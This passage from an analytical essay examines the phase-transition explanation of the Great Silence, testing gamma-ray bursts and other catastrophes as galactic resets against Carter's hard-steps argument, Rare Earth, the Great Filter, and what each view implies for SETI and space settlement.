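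Suppose every such hit wiped out all progress towards intelligence, and a planet with complex life needs 600 million undisturbed years to produce a civilization, as in the Belgrade models. With the models' decay time of 5 billion years, hits would have been 2.7 times as frequent 5 billion years ago as they are today. A planet's chance of 600 million quiet years from that point is about 1 in 12,000 on the higher estimate of the hit rate and about 1 in 4 on the lower. If only one in a thousand of a billion planets had complex life at the time, at least 85 or so would still have had long enough without a hit. Bursts might have suppressed intelligence in the young Galaxy, but on these numbers they stopped doing so billions of years ago.

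The true rate may be lower, because these estimates assume that bursts occur wherever stars form. The two main kinds are long bursts, which come from the collapse of massive stars, and short bursts, which probably come from merging neutron stars. Long bursts seem to occur more often in stars with few metals, meaning elements heavier than helium. This is probably because a star must spin fast to launch a jet. Metal-rich stars have stronger winds, which carry off mass and slow the star's rotation.

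In *Protecting Life in the Milky Way*, Stanek, Gnedin and colleagues (2006) tested whether long gamma-ray bursts follow star formation, using the five nearest with well-documented supernovae. All five occurred in faint galaxies with oxygen abundances between about a tenth and a half of the Sun's. Less than a quarter of present star formation takes place in galaxies that poor in metals, so if bursts followed star formation, the chance of finding all five in such galaxies would be about 0.1%. A deliberately large allowance for errors in the abundances raised the chance to only 2%, though five events are a small sample. Stanek and colleagues concluded that the Milky Way has been too rich in metals to host long bursts for at least the last several billion years.

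This result partly supports the phase-transition model because it gives a physical reason for bursts to become rarer as a galaxy ages. But it puts the decline far too early for the model. If long bursts stopped several billion years ago, intelligence has had that long to arise and spread, so the Great Silence is as puzzling as before.

Adrian Melott, who worked on the ozone models, disputed the conclusion in a comment on Stanek's paper (Melott 2006). He pointed out that the Milky Way's stars are a mixture, and that small metal-poor galaxies continue to merge with it, possibly every few hundred million years. Galaxies that host long bursts are also unusually likely to be merging or interacting. He cited a possible remnant of a burst in our own galaxy, no more than a few tens of thousands of years old. If correctly identified, it is strong evidence against a complete absence of recent bursts.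 Melott's argument makes it more plausible that a burst has affected Earth, but it doesn't restore the steady decline in bursts that Annis needed, because their timing would depend on when mergers brought in the right gas.

Later work has tried to include the metals directly. Piran and Jimenez (2014), in *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe*, used newer burst rates and luminosities to estimate the radiation reaching Earth, and compared it with the amount that would destroy the ozone layer. They found that the metal content of long-burst sites overlaps with that of stars in the Milky Way's disk by only a few percent. Gowanlock (2016), in *Astrobiological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts in the Milky Way Galaxy*, ran one model in which bursts follow star formation alone and another in which they also depend on metals. The burst rate falls over time, as Annis assumed, but Gowanlock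 suggests that bursts may be "both uncommon and less damaging than expected".

Gowanlock also discusses a 2015 calculation by Li and Zhang, who found that life could have survived in the Milky Way more than about 5 billion years ago if it can withstand a burst every 500 million years. So the disagreement is partly about biology, because whether a given burst history leaves the early Galaxy habitable depends on what we assume a burst does to life.

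Short bursts may matter more for Earth today than long ones. *Ground-level ozone following astrophysical ionizing radiation events* (2015) cites a review that ranks supernovae first among the likely astrophysical threats over a few hundred million years, followed by short bursts and then long ones. This ranking fits poorly with a model that treated long bursts as the main regulator.

### Whether an extinction is a reset

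The best candidate for a burst's effect on Earth is the late Ordovician extinction, about 443 million years ago. *Climatic and Biogeochemical Effects of a Galactic Gamma-Ray Burst* (2005) cites the argument that the extinction was worse for organisms at the surface or in shallow water, as we would expect from UVB damage. Thomas and colleagues reported in 2005 that the damage in their model was greatest at low and middle latitudes. The animals that repopulated the seas afterward came mostly from high latitudes, which seems to be unique among mass extinctions.

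There was also a brief ice age in the middle of a long warm period. The 2005 paper suggests that nitrogen dioxide from the burst could have helped to start it by blocking a few percent of sunlight. But an ice age with an ordinary cause would explain some of the same evidence. Cooling harms tropical species, which have nowhere warmer to go, so survivors would come disproportionately from high latitudes. Sandora (2019), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, still lists both a burst and the drift of a continent over a pole as possible causes of the cooling. He notes that people have at some point proposed every known environmental trigger for every mass extinction.

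The timing is also a problem. The extinction came in two waves about half a million years apart, but in the model, the atmosphere recovers from a burst within 20 years. A single burst could explain both waves only by setting off something much slower, such as the ice age.

The burst hypothesis is falsifiable. Thomas and colleagues wrote that a layer of iridium would indicate an impact and plutonium-244 a supernova, and that their scenario would produce neither. Evidence for a burst is harder to find, because the extra nitrates it should leave dissolve so easily in water that they would probably not last. The hypothesis remains possible, but the case for it is circumstantial.

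Ćirković and Vukotić argued that confirming that a gamma-ray burst caused the Ordovician extinction would strengthen the case for bursts as a regulation mechanism. It would show that a burst can cause a mass extinction, but not that a mass extinction resets evolution. The Ordovician one didn't, since fish, molluscs and many other animals survived it. Vukotić and Ćirković conceded in 2012 that even the largest extinctions did not return life to the stage before the Cambrian explosion, the rapid appearance of most major animal groups about 540 million years ago. They also allowed that extinctions might work as an "evolutionary pump" by opening up niches, as the end of the dinosaurs did for mammals.

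A gamma-ray burst could be a disaster for land animals and plankton without making life on the planet start again from microbes. Its direct radiation reaches only the hemisphere facing the burst, and Scalo and Wheeler calculate that about 50 metres of water would shield organisms from this radiation. The later loss of ozone affects the whole planet, but the extra ultraviolet light would hardly harm deep-sea and underground life, except by reducing its food supply.

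In a subtler defence, the 2008 article quotes the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who argued that mass extinctions are frequent and severe enough to "undo and reset any pattern" that builds up in normal times. If intelligence depends on an unlikely sequence of steps, an extinction could erase a planet's progress towards it by destroying the one lineage that was on its way there, even if thousands of other complex species survived.

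This is possible, but Earth's history gives it little support, since mammals produced a technological species so soon after the dinosaurs died out. Gould's claim was also about evolutionary trends in general, and it doesn't imply that the time to intelligence starts again from zero. If intelligence depends so heavily on luck, it may be rare even on planets that no burst strikes, which would remove the need for a regulation mechanism.

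Sandora compares three ways of modelling the effect of an extinction. In the setback model, which he says describes the fossil record well, a planet loses diversity for about 10 million years and then carries on. In the reset model, it loses all progress and needs about 100 million more uninterrupted years. In the third model, a moderate rate of extinction is better for intelligence than none at all.

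Earth has had a mass extinction about every 90 million years. In the setback model, recovering from extinctions at this rate takes up only about 11% of the available time, and extinctions would have to come at least once every 10 million years to prevent intelligence from evolving. That is more than ten times the rate of bursts within 2 kiloparsecs in the middle estimate above. Even in the reset model, a planet with Earth's extinction rate has a 98% chance of a gap long enough for intelligence to evolve within a billion years.

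Ćirković could reply, as Đošović and colleagues do about hazard rates in general, that an observation selection effect makes Earth a biased sample. This objection is fair against any argument from fossils alone, but it has less force against the atmospheric calculations, which depend on chemistry and not on whether Earth was lucky. They give a few years of ozone loss for a burst at 2 kiloparsecs.

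### Other candidates

Ćirković and Vukotić can answer that gamma-ray bursts are only placeholders in their model. A replacement would have to affect most of the Galactic habitable zone at roughly the same time, and it would need to have become much rarer in the recent past.

A supernova affects too small a region to reset life across the Galaxy. Thomas and colleagues wrote in 2007 that most are not a serious threat unless they explode within about 10 parsecs (33 light-years), and that one may have exploded 30–40 parsecs away some 2.8 million years ago without causing a major extinction. They estimated that a supernova occurs within 30 parsecs about once every 20 million years. Scaling by volume, we would expect one within 10 parsecs about every 540 million years. A planet may therefore face dangerous supernovae about as often as dangerous gamma-ray bursts, but each supernova affects only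 its immediate neighbourhood. Giant flares from neutron stars are weaker still. According to Gonzalez, the most powerful one observed by 2005 released about a millionth of the gamma-ray energy of a typical burst.

The decline is also doubtful. The rate of massive-star supernovae follows the rate of star formation. For their 2012 cellular automaton, Vukotić and Ćirković chose a star formation history that they describe as more complex than the usual near-exponential decay, because it fits observations of the Galaxy much better. If star formation rises and falls repeatedly, so does the rate of the catastrophes that depend on it, and the Galaxy need not become safe at a single moment.

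An outburst at the Galactic centre is the best candidate for a wide-reaching event, because one source could irradiate the whole habitable zone within tens of thousands of years. The centre contains a black hole of about 4 million solar masses, which would shine brightly if enough gas fell into it. But Earth is so far from the centre that an outburst shining equally in all directions would need about 15 times the energy of the burst in the 2005 ozone model to deliver the same dose. The outburst would also have to release that energy within the few years that ozone takes to recover. That requires about ten times the brightness at which radiation would normally push away the gas feeding the black hole.

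A dimmer outburst could cause a smaller but much longer-lasting loss of ozone, so this doesn't rule out the Galactic centre. Active nuclei were also more common in the early universe, which fits a decline. But the timing in any one galaxy depends on when gas reaches its centre, and the model can explain the Great Silence only if the last harmful outburst was recent enough.

Spiral-arm crossings fit neither requirement, because stars pass through the arms at different times and keep doing so for as long as the arms exist. During a crossing, a star may meet more gas clouds and more exploding stars. Vukotić and Ćirković mention crossings only as something a future three-dimensional model could include. It is also uncertain how much more dangerous the arms are. Scalo and Wheeler allowed for three times the average burst rate in an arm, but noted that astronomers still disagreed about whether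 arms make star formation more efficient or merely crowd the gas together.

Several weaker mechanisms could act together. In the Belgrade group's later work, Đošović and colleagues include bursts, supernovae, impacts and even self-inflicted disasters in a single catastrophe timescale. They therefore don't need to find one dominant regulator, but they lose the link to the Galaxy's physical history. The simulation doesn't show which combinations of hazards could produce the timescales it explores.

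Across all the simulation's combinations of timescales, an average of 392 of the 1,000 sites have a civilization at the end, even though catastrophes dominate more than half of the range examined. The catastrophe timescale stays fixed throughout each run, so the simulation can't test the central claim that civilizations appeared because catastrophes became rarer. In some runs the number of civilizations rises suddenly because of colonization.

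## The view that intelligence is rare, and what each view implies for humanity

Ćirković and Vukotić developed the phase transition partly as an alternative to a simpler explanation of the Great Silence, that intelligence hardly ever evolves. The physicist Brandon Carter gave the best-known argument for this view, using only two numbers.

### Carter's argument

In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, Carter (1983) compared the 4 billion years that evolution on Earth took to produce a civilization with the 10 billion years the Sun burns steadily. The two times agree to within a factor of about two. He could see no reason why they should, since evolution is slow because living things are complicated, while stars burn slowly because gravity is weak.

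T is the average time that intelligence would take to appear on a planet like Earth if conditions stayed favourable forever. T could be much shorter than the star's life, about equal to it, or much longer. Carter considered the second case unlikely from the start, because two unrelated processes would have to take about the same time by chance. If T were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared early in the Sun's life, and he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay.

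The remaining possibility is that T is much longer than the lifetimes of stars. Intelligence then almost never evolves in time, and anyone who can ask the question must live on one of the exceptional planets where it does. On most of those planets, intelligence will have taken a good part of the star's life to evolve, because a very early success would be even more exceptional. So if intelligence is extremely rare, we should expect the near match seen on Earth. Carter admitted that the argument is probabilistic and not watertight.

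Carter also estimated how many hard steps intelligence requires. If there are n steps, each with an average waiting time longer than the star's life, the chance of completing all of them by time t grows roughly as t<sup>n</sup>. On the planets that succeed, the last step comes on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the available time, which is halfway for one step and two thirds of the way for two. Because the Sun is about halfway through its life, Carter settled on one or two steps, perhaps the origin of the genetic code and the final advance in brain development. He calculated that even a single step would leave us alone in the Galaxy if its average waiting time were 10 billion times the Sun's life, or 10<sup>20</sup> years.

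Estimates of the number of hard steps have since risen. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, cite models in which land plants, if not the whole biosphere, die out 1 to 1.9 billion years from now. We would then be 70–80% of the way through the available time, which is a better fit for about three steps than for one. Carter considered a larger number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

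P. A. Wilson objected in 1994 that we can learn little about an average from a single case. That seems too strong. If T were 100 million years and the chance of success never changed, the probability of waiting 4 billion years would be e<sup>−40</sup>, or effectively zero. But we can't rule out from a single case that the chance did change, and was close to zero for most of Earth's history. The weak point in Carter's argument is therefore that he failed to think of a reason for delay.

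The middle case is also less far-fetched than he suggested. Suppose T is equally likely to fall in any of the eight tenfold ranges between 10<sup>8</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> years. The chance that it lies within a factor of two of the Sun's lifetime is then about 7.5%, against 71% for something longer. Once we exclude the short times, the odds favour Carter by more than nine to one, but only if nothing delayed us.

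### Rare Earth

Carter's argument would work even if planets like ours were common, whereas Ward and Brownlee's Rare Earth hypothesis starts from the conditions a planet must meet for complex life. In Ćirković's list of these conditions, the planet must orbit at the right distance from its star and have a large moon to stabilize its axis and therefore its climate. A giant planet such as Jupiter has to deflect comets and asteroids. The planet's interior must contain enough uranium and thorium to drive plate tectonics, which helps regulate the climate by recycling carbon. Finally, something like the Cambrian explosion has to happen, which requires its own unusual conditions.

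None of these needs to be extremely improbable. If the five were independent and each held on one planet in a hundred, only one planet in 10 billion would meet them all. The hypothesis also has the advantage over the phase transition of not requiring anything to happen across the whole Galaxy at once.

Its weakness is that the list comes from studying one inhabited planet. Earth has many unusual features, and without other examples it is hard to know which of them mattered. Jupiter's importance, for example, is uncertain. Ćirković cites simulations by Horner and Jones, who found that giant planets often increase the number of impacts on the inner planets. Removing one requirement can change the answer completely. In the example above, dropping Jupiter raises the share of suitable planets to one in 100 million, so a billion candidates would include about ten suitable planets instead of probably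 none.

Ćirković also objects that it makes little sense to ask what Earth would be like without Jupiter, because the two formed as parts of one system. This objection is fair, but it doesn't show that complex life is common. If the requirements for complex life depend on one another, we can't just multiply their separate probabilities, and we don't know how rare the combination is.

### Rare in time or in space

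Ćirković and colleagues answer Carter by criticizing what they see as a hidden assumption of gradualism in his argument. John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who developed Carter's argument, assumed that the probability of intelligence "increases monotonically with time", meaning that it never falls. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody would make this assumption about a spiral shell with a particular pitch angle, and that intelligence is a biological trait like any other.

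Their example from the early Earth is more persuasive. Life may have begun several times, taking only 10 to 100 million years each time, with impacts wiping it out until the bombardment eased. The date at which life finally lasted would then depend mostly on the impacts and be poor evidence of how hard it is for life to begin. If Galactic catastrophes did the same to intelligence, T could be short even though we arrived late, which is the kind of reason Carter couldn't think of.

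It could also explain the near match. If catastrophes become rare throughout the Galaxy at about the same date, and intelligence then appears on many planets, the fraction of each star's life that has passed by that date depends on when its planet formed. Most Earth-like planets are several billion years old and stars like the Sun last about 10 billion, so a fraction near one half would be ordinary. In that case Earth would be "rare in time, not in space".

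This reply relies on the million-planet simulation, in which noogenesis times range from 10<sup>8</sup> years, an estimate by the planetary scientist Christopher McKay, to 10<sup>16</sup> years, the expected lifetime of the Galaxy. About 26% of the planets need less than the 12 billion years available, so some 260,000 would produce intelligence if nothing interfered. Carter's 10<sup>20</sup> years is 10,000 times the upper limit, so the simulation leaves out the case in which one hard step makes us alone in the Galaxy.

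A more basic problem with the range is that the simulation draws a separate value of T for each planet. Nobody knows T, and a range of eight powers of ten is a reasonable way to express that ignorance. But drawing separate values turns ignorance about one quantity into real variety among planets, which guarantees that some of them produce intelligence quickly. If Earth-like planets all have roughly the same T, the same range implies about a one-in-four chance that intelligence is common and a three-in-four chance that most planets never produce it.

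Earth's history also fits the reply poorly. Ćirković and colleagues quote Stephen Jay Gould's remark that multicellular animals have existed for only the last sixth of life's history. For most of the time before that, life was microbial, and microbes are the organisms that a gamma-ray burst would harm least. Nobody has found a series of earlier animal faunas that catastrophes wiped out. If something delayed animals on Earth for 3 billion years, it probably wasn't catastrophes repeatedly destroying complex life.

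The reply shows that Carter's conclusion doesn't follow from the near match alone, because some cause of delay might explain the match equally well. This doesn't refute Carter, and Ćirković and colleagues claim little more. They say they are not making a case for other civilizations, and that the question "remains completely open".

### Later explanations

Oxygen is a better candidate for the cause of the delay on Earth. The astrophysicist Mario Livio suggested in 1999 that life could not move onto land until an ozone layer formed, and that the time this takes depends on the star's ultraviolet light. Since a star's mass determines both its ultraviolet output and its lifetime, the biological and stellar timescales would not be independent.

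Mills and colleagues extend this idea to the whole history of life. They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and are fairly even, as the hard-steps model predicts. They accept that this is part of the model's appeal.

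But a step that we see only once need not be improbable. Other lineages may have taken it and died out without trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of algae and plants, and biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species. If they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them. The first lineage to take a step may also prevent others from taking it, by occupying the niche or changing the environment. Oxygen, for instance, destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life began.

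On this account, humans came late because Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for each stage in turn. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have falsified that model. Carter could still ask why the geological delay is so close to the Sun's lifetime, but a match within a factor of two is not a very remarkable coincidence.

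In their explanation, as in the phase transition, the timing depends on a changing environment, but each planet's environment changes on its own schedule. Nothing common to all planets delays intelligence on the older ones, so if intelligence is a likely outcome, the Great Silence becomes harder to explain. Mills and colleagues reply that most people who work on SETI aren't puzzled by the silence, given how little they have searched. Jason Wright, one of the four coauthors, had made the same objection to Ćirković's book.

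Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that much of the paradox comes from multiplying best guesses in the Drake equation while ignoring how uncertain they are. Suppose we think it equally likely that one habitable planet in a thousand produces a civilization and that one in 10<sup>15</sup> does. For a billion planets, the expected number of civilizations is 500,000, yet there is a 50% chance that nobody else is there. Because an empty Galaxy was a serious possibility all along, there is much less need for the phase transition as an explanation, although this argument doesn't count against it directly.

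Robin Hanson and colleagues (2021) keep the hard steps and add rapid expansion. In their model, a few civilizations spread at a large fraction of the speed of light and prevent new ones from arising in the space they occupy, so newcomers like us can appear only before the universe fills up. We see no expanding civilizations because their light would reach us only shortly before they did. The universe also changes from empty to full in this model, but the model explains without catastrophes why the change hasn't reached us yet.

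### Living in a brief transition

Ćirković uses a similar selection effect to explain why we live in the short interval when the Galaxy is changing. If the transition lasts 100 million years in a Galaxy 10 billion years old, a random date has only a 1% chance of falling within it. In *Cosmic Irony*, he argues that we couldn't have arisen earlier, because catastrophes would have stopped us. We also couldn't have arisen much later, because more advanced life would already have taken the available places, just as nobody expects to find an unknown Stone Age tribe in present-day Europe.

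This explains why a newly arisen civilization finds itself in the transition, provided that the catastrophes were as thorough as the model requires. It doesn't explain why we belong to a new civilization. The physicist Ken Olum pointed out that a civilization spanning a galaxy might contain a billion times as many observers as ours. Even if 99% of civilizations were small, nearly all observers would live in the large ones. Ćirković and Vukotić treat this as a separate puzzle and say it is unclear how far their model helps. It is also a problem for anyone else who expects galaxy-wide civilizations to exist, including those who think that humans will found the first.

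### What the silence says about our future

Hanson introduced the term "Great Filter" in 1998 for whatever makes dead matter so unlikely to give rise to a civilization that spreads through space. If the filter is the rarity of intelligence, we have already passed it, and the silence doesn't imply that we are in danger. If it lies ahead, almost every civilization at our stage fails, and we should expect to fail too. Precautions would offer limited comfort, since earlier civilizations presumably tried the obvious ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that finding traces of life on another planet "would be bad news", because each early step that turns out to be easy makes it more likely that the hard one is still to come.

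In *On the Importance of SETI for Transhumanism*, a 2003 paper addressed to people who hope to overcome human limits through technology, Ćirković argues that if resets kept the Galaxy quiet, other civilizations can be numerous today and humanity can still have a long future. This reasoning is sound, because under the phase transition the silence is not evidence that civilizations destroy themselves. It isn't evidence that they survive either, and the risk of nuclear war is as high as before.

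He also hopes that a successful search would prove that a civilization can get past the filter. Only a civilization well ahead of ours could prove that, because one that has had radio for a century would face the same dangers as we do. The phase-transition model predicts that we will find no civilization much older than ours.

### Whether to search

If Rare Earth is right, there is little point in SETI. *Cosmic Irony* takes the phase transition as grounds for optimism, because other civilizations should be close enough to us in age to communicate. It also recommends looking in the outer parts of the Galactic habitable zone, where bursts and supernovae are less common.

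Civilizations that are "close in age" in the astronomical sense can still be millions of years apart. If civilizations arise evenly over a transition of 100 million years, the chance that a given one appeared within 10,000 years of ours is about 1 in 5,000. Most of those behind us have no transmitters yet. Many of those ahead of us would be millions of years ahead, long enough to have crossed the Galaxy if the Fermi–Hart timescale is at the short end of its range. The model therefore makes contact likely only if civilizations are very numerous or many of them do not expand. Ćirković also prefers to search for large feats of engineering, which suits old civilizations better than the young ones his model predicts.

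A better reason to search is that it costs very little. Ćirković points out that SETI takes a tiny share of scientific spending and also yields useful astronomy. These are enough to justify searching for anyone who isn't nearly certain that we are alone, whether or not they accept the phase transition.

### Whether a rare threat makes space settlement urgent

Ćirković and Vukotić conclude that technological development and the settlement of space should be "the foremost priorities" of global policy. They reason that a species is safe only once it can withstand a reset, and that a humanity confined to Earth has practically no chance of lasting as long as the Fermi–Hart timescale.

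That timescale is at least a million years, so the argument gives no reason to hurry. At Annis's present rate of one burst every 200 million years, the chance of a burst in the next century is 1 in 2 million. Waiting a thousand years before starting to prepare would add a risk of 1 in 200,000. When the astronomer William McCrea asked Carter about catastrophes in 1983, Carter replied that even ice ages develop so slowly compared with technology that "there would be adequate time to prepare countermeasures". A burst would come with less warning, but the long average interval between bursts leaves plenty of time to prepare.

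The model also counts against urgency. The transition can happen only if civilizations usually become immune before the next reset, and Ćirković and Vukotić expect them to do so quickly by astronomical standards. If they are right, nearly every civilization will become immune without making it a priority.

*Long-Term Prospects* (2016) discusses protection against supernovae and gamma-ray bursts. Settling other planets is one possible defence. The main harm from a burst would be several years of ozone loss, so a society could also prepare on Earth by storing food and growing crops under cover.

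The case for haste is much stronger if it rests on dangers that we create ourselves. Ćirković's 2003 paper lists nuclear war and the misuse of biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, any of which could strike within decades. Settlements beyond Earth might survive some of these. But technological development also creates these dangers, so making it a foremost priority requires some account of which technologies should come first. The argument from self-made dangers also doesn't depend on whether gamma-ray bursts have ever harmed a planet.

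The same paper gives competition as another reason to hurry. Ćirković compares the transition to a race in which many civilizations set off at nearly the same time to claim the Galaxy's resources, and he values SETI partly as a way to learn about rivals. Suppose that 1,000 civilizations arise over 100 million years, or one every 100,000 years on average. The chance that another competitor arises during a thousand-year delay is then about 1%. If we are halfway through the transition, about 500 civilizations have already started, and a thousand-year delay would hardly matter against the first one's lead of about 50 million years.

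Ćirković finds some consolation in the thought that if humanity destroys itself, others will still fill the Galaxy with life and values. *Cosmic Irony* acknowledges that, on the same view, bursts would also be destroying complex life in distant galaxies. If intelligence is rare, as Carter argues, there may never be anyone to replace us, so settling space as a safeguard against extinction matters more than it would if Ćirković and Vukotić were right.
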